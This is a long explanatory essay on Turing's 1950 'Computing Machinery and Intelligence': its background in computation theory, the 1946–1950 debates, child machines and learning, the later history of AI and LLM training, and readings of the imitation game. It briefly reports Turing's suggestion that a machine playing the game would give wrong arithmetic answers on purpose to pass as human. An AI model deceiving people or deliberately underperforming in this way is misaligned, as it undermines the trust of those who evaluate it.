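# Turing's 1950 claim that digital computers could behave intelligently, and how it has been judged

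## Computers and the dispute about machine thought before 1950

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) argued that digital computers, which many of his contemporaries took for fast calculators, could behave intelligently if they had enough memory, enough speed and the right programme. He framed the claim using the imitation game, in which an interrogator must tell two hidden players apart using only typed questions. He thought a suitable computer could do well as one of the players. Robin Gandy, his friend and former student, recalled that Turing wanted to persuade people that computers were "not merely calculating engines" (quoted in Gonçalves, 2022, *Can machines think?*).

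The paper grew out of a mathematical account of computing that Turing had developed in 1936 and a public argument, which began in 1946, over whether the new machines had anything to do with thought.

### The person who computes

Until the 1940s a computer was usually a person. Copeland and Proudfoot write in *Alan Turing* that many thousands of them worked in business, government and research before the electronic machines arrived. At Los Alamos, where American physicists were designing the atomic bomb, roomfuls of clerks with desk calculators did the arithmetic. Turing wrote in 1950 that the human computer follows fixed rules and has no authority to depart from them in any detail. The rules are in a book, which changes whenever the computer starts a new job, and the computer has as much paper as the work needs.

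Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, had also started from a person computing on paper. The Entscheidungsproblem, or "decision problem", was whether some general method could tell, for any formula in a standard system of logic, whether that formula is provable. Turing showed that no such method exists. To do so he needed an exact account of what a method is, which he based on what people do when they compute on paper.

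Turing began by simplifying the paper on which the computer writes. A child's arithmetic book has pages of squares, but a single strip of squares, a tape, works as well. The number of different symbols must be finite, because among infinitely many some would be too alike to tell apart. For the same reason, there must be a finite number of possible "states of mind", meaning whatever the person has to keep track of at a given moment. The computer can also take in only a limited number of squares at once. The work then splits into steps too small to divide further. In each step, the computer changes a symbol on a square in view or looks at a different square nearby, and may also enter a new state of mind. The symbols in view and the present state of mind together determine what happens next.

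A machine can do all of this. It needs a scanner that moves along the tape and an internal setting for each state of mind. Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately forever and has four settings, which Copeland and Proudfoot label a to d. In state a, the machine prints 0, moves one square to the right and goes into state b. In b, it moves right without printing and goes into c. In c, it prints 1, moves right and goes into d. In d, it moves right without printing and returns to a.

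"State of mind" looks like a weak spot here, since it is the only mental term in the analysis. To avoid relying on it, Turing imagined a human computer who does one step at a sitting, then goes away and forgets everything, leaving a note that explains how to continue. The note and the symbols on the tape then completely determine the progress of the calculation, so the analysis no longer needs to mention a mind. He did not present this as a proof that his machines cover every possible computation, and wrote that any argument for that must ultimately appeal to intuition. He also had other support, including a proof that his definition picks out the same calculations as a very different one by the American logician Alonzo Church.

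Turing's later argument also depends on the universal machine, which he introduced in his 1936 paper. He could write the instructions for any machine of the kind the paper described as a string of symbols on a tape. The universal machine was a single machine that could read those instructions and do, step by step, what the other machine would have done.

### Store, executive unit and control

The first large electronic computers fell short of that design. Colossus, which British codebreakers used from 1944, and the American ENIAC of 1945 did not store programmes in memory, so operators had to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new task. A machine at Manchester University became the first electronic computer to run a stored programme, on 21 June 1948.

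In the *Mind* paper, Turing divided a digital computer into three parts and matched them to the human computer's equipment. The store holds information and corresponds to the human computer's paper, both the sheets used for working and the pages of the rule book. The executive unit carries out the individual operations. Most machines can perform fairly long operations, such as multiplying two ten-digit numbers, while some can perform only steps as simple as writing down a 0. The control makes sure the machine follows its instructions correctly and in the right order.

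The machine stores each instruction as a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217, the last two digits, 17, stand for an operation, here addition, and the other digits give the positions of the numbers to be added. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in 4302. The control normally takes instructions in the order in which they are stored, but some instructions send it elsewhere. For example, an instruction might send it to position 6707 for its next instruction if position 4505 contains 0, and otherwise let it carry straight on. Such instructions allow a short list to run repeatedly until some condition holds. Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to ask at the cobbler's every morning whether her shoes are ready. She can tell him each day, or she can put up one notice in the hall, which he reads on his way out and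 destroys when he comes home with the shoes.

### Discrete states and universality

Turing classed digital computers among what he called discrete-state machines, which move in separate steps between clearly distinct states. He admitted that strictly speaking no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between on and off, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

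Turing's example was a wheel with three positions. It clicks round 120 degrees once a second unless someone outside holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of the positions. Two lines of a table fully describe the wheel's movement, and a third describes the lamp.

| | Wheel at q1 | Wheel at q2 | Wheel at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, lever on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
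| Lamp | dark | dark | lit |

Anyone who has the table and knows the starting position and what happens to the lever can predict the wheel's behaviour as far ahead as they like. Turing contrasted this with the universe as a whole, where shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Small errors do not grow this way in a discrete-state machine.

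Because discrete-state machines are predictable in this way, a digital computer can mimic any of them, a property called universality. The computer works out each next state by following the machine's table, and if it does this fast enough, its outputs match the machine's and an interrogator could not tell the two apart. It needs enough storage to hold the table and a new programme for each machine it mimics. Turing concluded that all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, whatever they are made of. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design that he never completed, would have run on wheels and cards, so Turing gave no theoretical weight to the fact that modern computers and nervous systems both use electricity.

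This greatly simplified the claim about intelligence, because Turing no longer had to ask about machines of every kind. He could ask whether one digital computer, with more storage, more speed and a suitable programme, would play the imitation game well. The argument covers only discrete-state machines, however, and Turing knew that a brain may not be one. According to Gonçalves (2024) in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, Turing wrote in 1948 that the brain is probably a continuous machine, though very similar to many discrete ones.

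### How small the machines were

Turing measured memory by storage capacity, the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, which we now count in bits. The wheel has three states and so a capacity of about 1.6. For the Manchester computer he gave about 165,000, which means that its possible states number 2 to the power 165,000, or roughly a 1 followed by 50,000 zeros. (The itemised list that he added a few lines later comes to 174,380.)

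The Manchester machine had an immense number of possible states, but its memory of 165,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes, is tiny by modern standards. Turing compared it with paper. A hundred sheets, each with room for 50 lines of 30 digits, hold about as much as three Manchester machines, so one machine could store about 33 sheets of figures.

Turing thought the main obstacle to machine intelligence was a lack of storage. In his *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947), he described the machine he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory, a government research institute near London. It would do any job a human computer could do, in one ten-thousandth of the time, but he guessed that its main memory of about 200,000 binary digits was comparable to a minnow's. Speed made a computer commercially worthwhile, but he held that any genuine intelligence would need far more storage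 than anyone could yet provide.

### The argument from 1946 to 1950

On 7 November 1946 *The Times* published a letter from Douglas Hartree, professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, who objected to the phrase "electronic brain". He argued that such machines do only what their operators instruct them to do. Two days later the *Surrey Comet* reported on "Britain's new electronic brain" and described Turing as the pioneer of the scheme. *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* reproduces the *Comet* report.

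Hartree supported the development of computers. He had helped to secure Royal Society money for the computing laboratory at Manchester, and he worked with the team that built Cambridge's machine. Gonçalves writes in *Lady Lovelace's Objection* that Hartree valued the computer for its unprecedented speed of calculation and had in mind uses in physics, logistics, energy and warfare. Turing was thinking about biology and cognition. Around the same time, he wrote to Ross Ashby, who studied the brain as a control system, that modelling the brain interested him more than practical computing did.

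On 20 February 1947 Turing lectured on his design to the London Mathematical Society and spoke of machines that would learn from experience. Copeland and Proudfoot call it the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. The design made little progress that year because the laboratory's management stopped work on a small test version. In the summer of 1948 Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery", a report for the same laboratory, which ends with an early form of the imitation game that uses chess instead of conversation.

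That year he also moved to Manchester, as deputy director of the computing laboratory under Max Newman. Newman, a mathematician, had led a codebreaking section during the war, and his Cambridge lectures on logic had started Turing on the work that led to the 1936 paper. He would support Turing in the coming argument, but two of Turing's main critics worked at the same university.

Geoffrey Jefferson (1886–1961), a professor of neurosurgery, gave the Lister Oration in London on 9 June 1949 under the title "The Mind of Mechanical Man". He argued that no one should call a machine the equal of a brain until it could write sonnets out of feeling. *The Times* reported the speech the next day and printed Turing's reply the day after. That month Hartree published a book on calculating machines that repeated his 1946 protest.

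The other was Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian-born chemist who had left Germany in 1933 and had recently given up chemistry for a chair in social studies. He and the philosopher Dorothy Emmet brought the parties together on 27 October 1949 for a seminar on the mind and the computing machine in Manchester's philosophy department. Surviving notes of the discussion record remarks by Turing, Newman and Polanyi.

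Another meeting followed in December, though the evidence for it is weaker. Jules Bogue, an industrialist and neighbour of Newman's, mentioned it in a Christmas card to an American colleague, adding that a digital computer "might have sorted the arguments out a bit". Jefferson later recalled Turing coming to his house after a philosophy meeting and cycling home past midnight in the winter rain. Gonçalves also places that evening in December, and thinks the two men had their liveliest exchanges then. This date rests partly on Jefferson's memory of the weather, but it fits the October notes, which record no exchange between them. Turing certainly read the oration, since his copy, with pencil marks in the margin, is now in the archive of King's College, Cambridge.

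Turing wrote his paper early in 1950, and *Mind* published it that October. Gonçalves reads it as essentially a reply to Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. The contents support this reading to a good extent, since answers to nine objections fill nearly half the paper and Turing quotes both Hartree and Jefferson. But Turing believed machines could behave intelligently before the dispute began. In his design report of late 1945, he had already suggested that engineers could probably make a computer play very good chess. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), he was content with chess as the test until Jefferson and Polanyi pressed for a command of human language.

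## What Turing said intelligence adds to calculation

Turing would not have considered a computer intelligent just because it won at chess. In his 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004), he said it would probably be quite easy to write instructions that let his machine beat an average player. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the United States, had told him of winning games by following a rule of thumb. But Turing told his audience, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience."

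Three years later, in the *Mind* paper, Turing suggested that a machine behaves intelligently when it departs from "the completely disciplined behaviour involved in computation". The departure had to be slight, so that the machine did not behave randomly or get stuck in pointless loops.

Turing explained what he meant by discipline in the lines just before this. Someone who uses a machine for a calculation wants a clear picture of its state at every moment, and Turing knew from writing programmes for the Manchester computer that this was a struggle. He expected a person teaching a machine to know very little about what was going on inside it, but still to be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He therefore found it strange to insist, as Ada Lovelace's followers did, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do.

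Intelligent behaviour cannot depart from the machine's own rules, because a digital computer always follows them. Turing asked how learning could change these rules if they already determine how the machine will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, which are meant to hold temporarily, and he suggested a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. A chess programme, for example, might keep a score for each type of move and revise the scores after every game. Its play would change completely over the years while the programme stayed the same.

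### Discipline and initiative

In 1947 Turing had said that the staff of a computing laboratory would need "discipline" to keep track of what they were doing. He said people had so far treated the machines as slaves, giving them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail. He described a machine whose initial instructions could modify themselves when there was good reason. The instructions might eventually change beyond recognition but still produce worthwhile results, perhaps by a much more efficient method. Nobody would have foreseen this at the start. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who goes well beyond what the teacher taught, and he felt obliged to call the machine intelligent.

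Turing said that the ability to alter instructions provides a mechanism for learning but does not get us very far. He also asked people not to expect infallibility or too much originality from a machine. He thought that mathematicians' long training was rather like putting instruction tables into a machine, and that even after it, no one person adds very much to human knowledge.

In his 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery", Turing wrote that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. The universal machine, which carries out whatever instructions it receives, has discipline in its most extreme form. A teacher can communicate only with a pupil that has some discipline, but discipline alone does not produce intelligence. Turing called whatever else intelligence requires "initiative", and he admitted that this would have to serve as a definition.

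Turing's definition of initiative is thin, since it identifies initiative only as what remains of intelligence once discipline is taken away. In the 1948 report, initiative is added to discipline, whereas in the 1950 *Mind* paper intelligent behaviour departs from discipline. The two descriptions agree if the rules leave some choices open, because a machine can then obey all its rules and still have to choose what to do next.

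A method that Turing suggested in 1948 supports this reading. Researchers could start with a fully disciplined machine and let it make more and more "choices" or "decisions", until its behaviour followed from a fairly small number of general principles. It would then have "grown up" and no longer need interference. Turing wanted researchers to try both this method and a second one, in which they would start with an unorganised machine and teach it discipline and initiative together.

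### Intelligence as search

Turing's best clue to the nature of initiative was search. He wrote in 1948 that many problems requiring initiative amount to finding a number with a certain property. Such problems go far beyond arithmetic, because one can number all the possible programmes for a universal machine and then look for one that does a particular job. The crudest method is to test each number in turn. But Turing thought the number of a useful programme would normally lie between 2 to the power 1,000 and 2 to the power 1,000,000. Even the smaller of these has 302 digits, so no machine could ever count that far.

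Turing suggested building a system of logic into the machine instead, such as that of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The rules of such a system often permit several steps at the same point in a proof. The machine could work through the possible combinations of steps until it proved a theorem that gave the answer, searching among proofs instead of numbers. Turing expected research on machine intelligence to be largely about "intellectual searches" of this kind.

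He compared them with two other kinds of search, evolutionary and cultural. Evolution is a search for combinations of genes that survive, and its success suggested to him that "intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search". On cultural search, he wrote that a person develops no intellectual power in isolation and must spend about 20 years absorbing other people's techniques before perhaps making a few discoveries. The human community as a whole therefore carries out the search for new techniques.

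The comparison with evolution is only an analogy. It shows that a search can produce very intricate results, but not that people think by searching. Search alone cannot be what intelligence adds to calculation, because a machine that tests every number in order is searching and is still completely disciplined. Much depends on how the searcher decides where to look.

### Sixty workers for fifty years

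By 1950 Turing thought the remaining problem was mainly one of programming. He guessed that a machine would need no more than a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game satisfactorily. He wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that rate, sixty people working every day for 50 years would write about 1.1 billion digits, which is just enough if none are discarded.

Turing said that sixty workers, a modest staff for such a project, might write the programme by hand, and he concluded only that a quicker method seemed desirable. His calculation leaves out a greater difficulty, which is that the workers would need to know what to write. His 1948 remark about irregular verbs suggests why this is hard. He wrote that people learn by long experience to apply very complicated rules that they cannot put into words.

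### The child machine

Turing traced an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience. He suggested writing a programme that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one that simulates an adult's. He hoped that a child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because the first programme could then be short. He assumed as a first approximation that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

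Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt. The experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learnt, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution: the machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who has found the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help.

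Turing did not think it mattered much that a machine without legs could not go out and fill the coal scuttle, or that other children would make fun of it at school. He cited Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing as a small child, to show that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate with each other.

Turing defined rewards and punishments by their effects. A punishment signal makes the events shortly before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. These definitions do not require the machine to feel anything. Turing mentioned that he had taught one such machine a few things, though by a method too unorthodox to count as a real success. Copeland thinks Turing probably meant a machine from the 1948 report that existed only on paper and that he worked by hand.

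That machine's rules left many choices blank. When it reached a blank, it chose 0 or 1 at random, and Turing entered the choice in pencil. A pleasure signal turned all the pencil entries into ink, while a pain signal erased them, so the machine had to choose again. In a small example, the machine soon began repeating actions B and A, until Turing broke the loop with a pain signal.

He also trained a larger machine of this type, with an external memory, to work as a universal machine. But he first applied a continuous "pain" signal and watched thousands of the machine's moves to work out how it was organised. He then began rewarding the right choices and punishing the wrong ones. Turing called the technique a little disappointing because nobody teaches a child that way. It also required the teacher to discover how the pupil worked, while the teacher he imagined in 1950 would know very little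 about that.

Turing also argued that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the total number of signals. Each signal carries at most one bit, so conveying a billion bits at one signal a second would take almost 32 years. Turing imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" only by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, and thought the child would end up very sore.

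He therefore wanted "unemotional" channels of communication as well. The teacher would first use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some language, perhaps a symbolic one. The teacher could then give orders in that language, and would need far fewer rewards and punishments.

### Searching at random

Turing thought it wise to include a random element in a learning machine, and illustrated random search with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9 × 9 = 81. A systematic search upwards from 51 finds it on the 31st attempt. A search that picks at random from the 149 numbers in the range, with repeats allowed, takes 149 attempts on average and has only about a 19 per cent chance of finding 81 within 31 attempts.

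The systematic method is clearly better for this puzzle, and it never takes more than 149 attempts. Turing's argument for random search applies where there are many solutions, because a systematic searcher may then have to test an enormous block of candidates that contains none. Suppose a million candidates include a thousand solutions, all at the far end. The systematic searcher has to test 999,001 candidates to reach the first solution, whereas a random searcher needs about a thousand attempts on average. The random searcher also doesn't have to record earlier attempts.

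Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and he expected a very large number of behaviours to do so. A random element in the machine only helps with the search. He noted that the machine could use the digits of π instead of throwing a die, and that an observer could not normally tell the difference.

### A child machine with logic built in

Turing left open how much the child machine should contain at the start. A programmer could make it as simple as possible or build in a complete system of logical inference. In the second case, definitions and propositions would take up most of its memory. The machine would treat some propositions as well-established facts and others as conjectures, proved theorems or statements by an authority. It could also hold expressions that have the form of a proposition but are neither believed nor disbelieved.

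Some propositions would be imperatives. Turing wanted the machine to carry out an imperative automatically as soon as it classed that imperative as well established. His example was homework:

1. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine records as a well-established fact that the teacher has said this.
2. The machine already holds, as another well-established fact, that everything the teacher says is true.
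3. It combines the two and adds "Do your homework now" to its well-established facts.
4. Because of the way its makers built it, the machine starts the homework.

A machine could draw correct conclusions without doing anything, so Turing had to add a last step, beyond inference, in which the machine acts on an imperative it has accepted.

Turing did not require the machine's logical system to satisfy strict logicians. He thought it could do without Russell's hierarchy of types, which sorts classes to prevent contradictions. The teacher could instead give the machine a cautious imperative, such as not to use a class unless it lies inside one the teacher has mentioned. Turing compared this to telling someone not to go too near the edge of an unfenced cliff.

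The most important imperatives would tell the machine which rule of logic to apply next. The rules permit very many steps at each stage of an argument. A machine may validly infer "Socrates is a man or it is raining" from "Socrates is a man", and it can keep adding alternatives forever without making a mistake or any progress. Turing wrote that such choices make "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both are equally sound. In the number puzzle, a brilliant reasoner would notice that the answer has to be a perfect square, which leaves seven candidates, the second of which is 81.

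Turing suggested imperatives such as "When Socrates is mentioned, use the syllogism in Barbara", the pattern that leads from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal". Another was not to use a method if the machine had proved a different one quicker. The teacher could supply some of these, and the machine could arrive at others by generalising from experience.

The built-in rules keep the machine's reasoning sound, but it still has to learn which permitted steps are worth taking, so Turing did not claim that inference alone is intelligence. *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence* (Muggleton, 2012) credits the *Mind* paper with a 50-year research programme for logic-based machine learning. That account fits this design well, but Turing proposed two designs and did not choose between them.

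### What became of built-in logic

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a programme with built-in rules of logic that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It usually worked backwards from the theorem, looking for an established result from which the theorem would follow, and it used rules of thumb to avoid trying every possible proof. This is very close to the intellectual search that Turing had described in a 1948 report. But he never published the report, and Copeland credits Newell and Simon with popularising the idea of intelligence as search.

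John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed the Advice Taker in 1958. It would store information as sentences in formal logic, and people would improve its behaviour by telling it things instead of reprogramming it. In McCarthy's example, the programme is given the facts that it is at a desk at home and that the car is at home too, along with the goal of getting to the airport. It infers that it should walk to the car and drive. As in Turing's homework example, the programme acts when it deduces an imperative. The Advice Taker remained a proposal, but it influenced a lot of later work on reasoning with logic.

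The early researchers left out much of the teaching that Turing had proposed. In 1955 McCarthy, Shannon and two colleagues proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth College, based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Gonçalves rightly contrasts this with Turing's expectation that machines would learn mainly from experience. But Turing had also suggested starting with a fully disciplined machine and giving it initiative step by step, which is fairly close to the Dartmouth group's approach.

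Expert systems, which became one of the successes of this tradition, drew conclusions from rules that engineers collected by interviewing specialists. Copeland also describes CYC, a system for common-sense reasoning that could work out from "Garcia is finishing a marathon run" that Garcia is wet. Somebody first had to give it the facts that running a marathon takes great exertion, that people sweat when they exert themselves, and that anything that sweats is wet. *LLMersion* (2026) describes the economics of hand-written rules similarly, saying that specialists had to write every capability. Turing pointed to this labour in his sum about the sixty workers.

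Some researchers now want to combine learning with explicit rules. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, start from Turing's child machine and add a small reasoning programme that ranks possible actions by the ethical rules they break. In one of their examples, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth would endanger a life (priority 100) and lying would break the rule of truthfulness (priority 50), so the programme ranks the lie above the truth. However, another part of the system has to recognise that a life is in danger, and if it gets the situation wrong, valid reasoning will lead to a bad choice.

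### Trained networks and present methods

Turing's 1948 report also described networks of simple units that a trainer could organise from outside. Each unit had two inputs and gave the output 0 only when both were 1. The trainer set a switch on every connection to either reverse the signal or block it. Copeland points out a mistake in the design, which is that the networks could not perform some very simple logical operations without a small change to the switches. Turing worked on the networks only with pencil and paper, and seems never to have simulated them once he had a computer.

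Others developed trainable networks without knowing of this work. In 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology simulated networks of up to 128 units on a computer and trained them to recognise simple patterns. Frank Rosenblatt extended the approach a few years later. In the mid-1980s a group in San Diego trained a network to form the past tenses of English verbs. It gave correct answers for irregular verbs it had not been trained on, such as "weep" and "cling". In 1948 Turing had hoped to find something like irregular verbs in his own machines, but the experiments were too laborious to do by hand.

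Today's large language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a model commonly learns first to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. People then rank some of its answers, and developers use the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model. The reward model scores further answers from the language model, and an algorithm adjusts the language model based on those scores.

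This second stage is close to what Turing meant by rewards and punishments. It even has a random element, because the model draws its answers at random from those to which it assigns a high probability. It also has the limitation he described. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the reward model gives a single number for a complete answer and does not assess the intermediate steps. A number can carry more information than a yes or no, but it does not show which sentence was wrong.

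Most of the information arrives in the first stage of training, when the text supplies the right answer after every prediction. This meets Turing's demand for a channel that carries more information than rewards can, though he had imagined a teacher giving orders. He also expected his pupil to learn through rewards to obey a language and then to learn other things through that language, whereas a language model learns the language first and receives rewards later. Drechsler and Plump note a similar difference, which is that developers usually add most of the training in good behaviour after the model has acquired its general abilities.

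Large language models are trained on far more material than Turing assumed. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) puts the training material of a large model such as Meta's Llama at about 10 trillion words, which would take about 127,000 years to read aloud at 150 words a minute without stopping. Children also learn by talking with other people, while a model in its first stage only predicts text that already exists. These models therefore resemble Turing's proposal much less in their education than in their general plan, in which a fairly short initial programme acquires its abilities through training, and in the result, which their makers only partly understand.

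Some researchers are trying to make the training more like a child's. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning* (2026) trained small models on things adults had said to children, then rewarded them using a model of how caregivers respond to children's utterances. Drechsler and Plump describe "model raising", a proposal to present training material in a planned order and as first-person experience, so that a model acquires values along with knowledge from the beginning.

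Others have turned Turing's test into a reward. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a student model answers a question, and a judge model tries to tell the student's answer from that of a stronger teacher model. The student earns a reward when the judge cannot tell them apart. The judge does not receive the correct answer, yet the results came within 3.1 percentage points of the best method in every subject tested. The comparison included methods that reward correct answers directly. This training is a search for behaviour that satisfies a criterion, which is how Turing described learning.

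He might have had reservations about this. In a 1951 broadcast, which *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* quotes, Turing warned that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that it automatically developed a structure chosen in advance, and he called this a gross form of cheating. Gonçalves concludes that a machine built specifically to pass the test does not qualify for it. That seems too strict, since in 1950 Turing wrote of preparing a machine for the imitation game by teaching it. His warning was about a teacher who chooses the structure beforehand, whereas people who train neural networks choose the goal and leave the training to find the structure.

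## The imitation game and the question it replaced

Turing opened the *Mind* paper with the question "Can machines think?" Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions followed the normal use of the words, he argued, the question would have to be settled by a survey such as a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. In the same paragraph, he proposed to replace the question rather than look for better definitions. The new question would be closely related to the original and "expressed in relatively unambiguous words".

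Ordinary usage was against Turing anyway, because it made a thinking machine almost a contradiction in terms. Gonçalves quotes the *Oxford English Dictionary* of the time, which contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". Someone who had attended the Manchester seminars cited this definition in one of the first responses to the paper.

Later in the paper Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". But he wrote that he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new question was a fair substitute. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. These remarks are consistent if he was objecting to how people used the words in 1950, since usage could change and give the question a clearer meaning.

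Turing still had to say what counted as a machine. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique, including experimental methods that produced machines their builders could not explain, and to exclude human beings born in the usual way. But biologists might one day grow a whole person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that building a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers.

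### The rules

Turing's game is played by a man (A), a woman (B), and an interrogator (C), who can be of either sex. C sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. After questioning them both, C must say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly, while B tries to help C answer correctly.

In Turing's example, C asks X how long his or her hair is. If X is the man, he might answer that it is shingled, a short women's cut of the period, and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B's best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should not listen to the other player, but this won't help, because the man can type the same thing.

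The players type their answers so that their voices do not give them away. Ideally a teleprinter connects the two rooms, though an intermediary could also repeat the questions and answers. The players may boast about their charms, strength or heroism, but the interrogator cannot ask them to prove it. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. He also did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

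The interrogator, C, may ask about almost anything else. In Turing's sample questions, C asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying he never could write poetry. The player solves a simple chess problem in 15 seconds. Asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, the player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing did not comment on the mistake, but he wrote later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would expose it. He assumed a machine's best strategy was to give the answers a person would naturally give.

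Turing added one more condition because of extra-sensory perception, the subject of the last of the nine objections he considered. He thought this objection quite strong. He would have liked to discredit telepathy, but he believed that the statistical evidence for it was overwhelming, and he feared that it might be especially relevant to thinking. In his example, C holds a playing card and asks each player for its suit, 400 times over. Random guessing gives about 100 right answers, and the machine gets 104. A man with telepathic gifts gets 130, a score that a guesser would reach less than once in a thousand attempts, so C can tell which is which. C might also have psychokinetic powers and influence the machine's random number generator, so that it guessed better than chance.

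Turing compared telepathy to a player listening with an ear to the wall while the interrogator, C, talked to himself. To prevent it, he proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room". Few scientists would now accept the evidence for telepathy that worried him, but the room has the same purpose as the typed answers.

### How the question changed

On page 434 Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the part of A, and whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as when a man and a woman play. He wrote that these questions replace "Can machines think?" Answering them requires comparing how often interrogators go wrong in games with a machine and in games without one.

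By page 436 the question has changed. Turing imagined a reader asking why not try the experiment straight away, with a number of interrogators and statistics on their success. He answered that he was asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well, not whether the computers then available would, so a poor performance by the Manchester machine would not have counted against him. This wording also leaves out the comparison with the man and the woman, and does not specify how well a computer must do.

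On page 442 Turing used universality to narrow the question to whether one particular computer, suitably enlarged, speeded up and programmed, could play A's part satisfactorily, "the part of B being taken by a man". Universality justifies asking about a single computer instead of any imaginable one, but it does not explain why B is now a man.

Gonçalves counts four pairings of players in the paper.

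| Player A | Player B | Page | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 433 | Introduces the rules |
| Machine | Woman | 434 | Replaces "Can machines think?" |
| Digital computer | Another machine | 441, 451–452 | Illustrates how one machine can mimic another |
| Machine | Man | 442 | Restates the question for one computer |

Turing said that a machine takes A's part but did not mention B, so the woman in the second pairing is an inference. His example for the third pairing was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities. It gives a slightly inexact answer when asked for the value of π. A digital computer could not predict that answer, but it could choose at random among five values from 3.12 to 3.16, giving 3.14 slightly more than half the time. The interrogator would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. Gonçalves thinks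 that Turing varied the players deliberately and that the man-woman and machine-machine games, whose outcomes he took as known, served as controls for the other two.

### Must the machine pretend to be a woman?

Read literally, page 434 only replaces player A with a machine. B is still a woman and the interrogator still has to identify her, so the machine must pretend to be a woman. The philosopher Susan Sterrett built on this reading in *Turing's two tests for intelligence* (2000), arguing that Turing's paper contains two tests, which he wrongly presented as equivalent. In what she calls the Original Imitation Game Test, a man and a machine play separate rounds against a woman, both pretending to be the woman, and the experimenter compares their success. In the Standard Turing Test, the interrogator questions a machine and a man together and has to say which is which. In *Making the right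 identification in the Turing test* (2000), Traiger also rejected the standard interpretation in favour of a test based on the opening game.

In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test*, Sterrett prefers the original test because it can measure the machine's performance against the man's. In Sterrett's hypothetical example, the man fools the interrogator in 1 per cent of his rounds and the machine in 3 per cent. Both do badly, but the machine does better than the man. The standard test cannot give this result because the man in it does not have to impersonate anyone. Its outcome also depends heavily on the interrogator's skill, whereas in the original test a skilled interrogator makes the task harder for both the man and the machine.

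Sterrett also thinks that impersonation is a better sign of intelligence than similarity to a human. A man pretending to be a woman has to notice which of his habitual answers would give him away, suppress them and invent others. Gender suits this purpose because it shapes so many habits of speech, but other kinds of impersonation would do. Sterrett's example is the television show *To Tell the Truth*, in which a panel had to pick the genuine contestant from three. In one episode, two impostors pretended to be a professional sponge diver. When a panellist asked one of them about the most dangerous enemy he met underwater, he said it was carelessness. When the panellist pressed him for living things, he mentioned sharks and barracuda, "but nothing really". Three of the four panellists voted for him.

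Copeland argues that Turing probably did not intend the machine to impersonate a woman. On page 442 of the 1950 paper, a man takes the part of B. In a 1951 broadcast Turing asked whether a computer could "imitate a brain", and in 1952 he said that the machine must try to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks Turing included the man-woman game for scoring, because it shows how often interrogators go wrong when the impostor is human.

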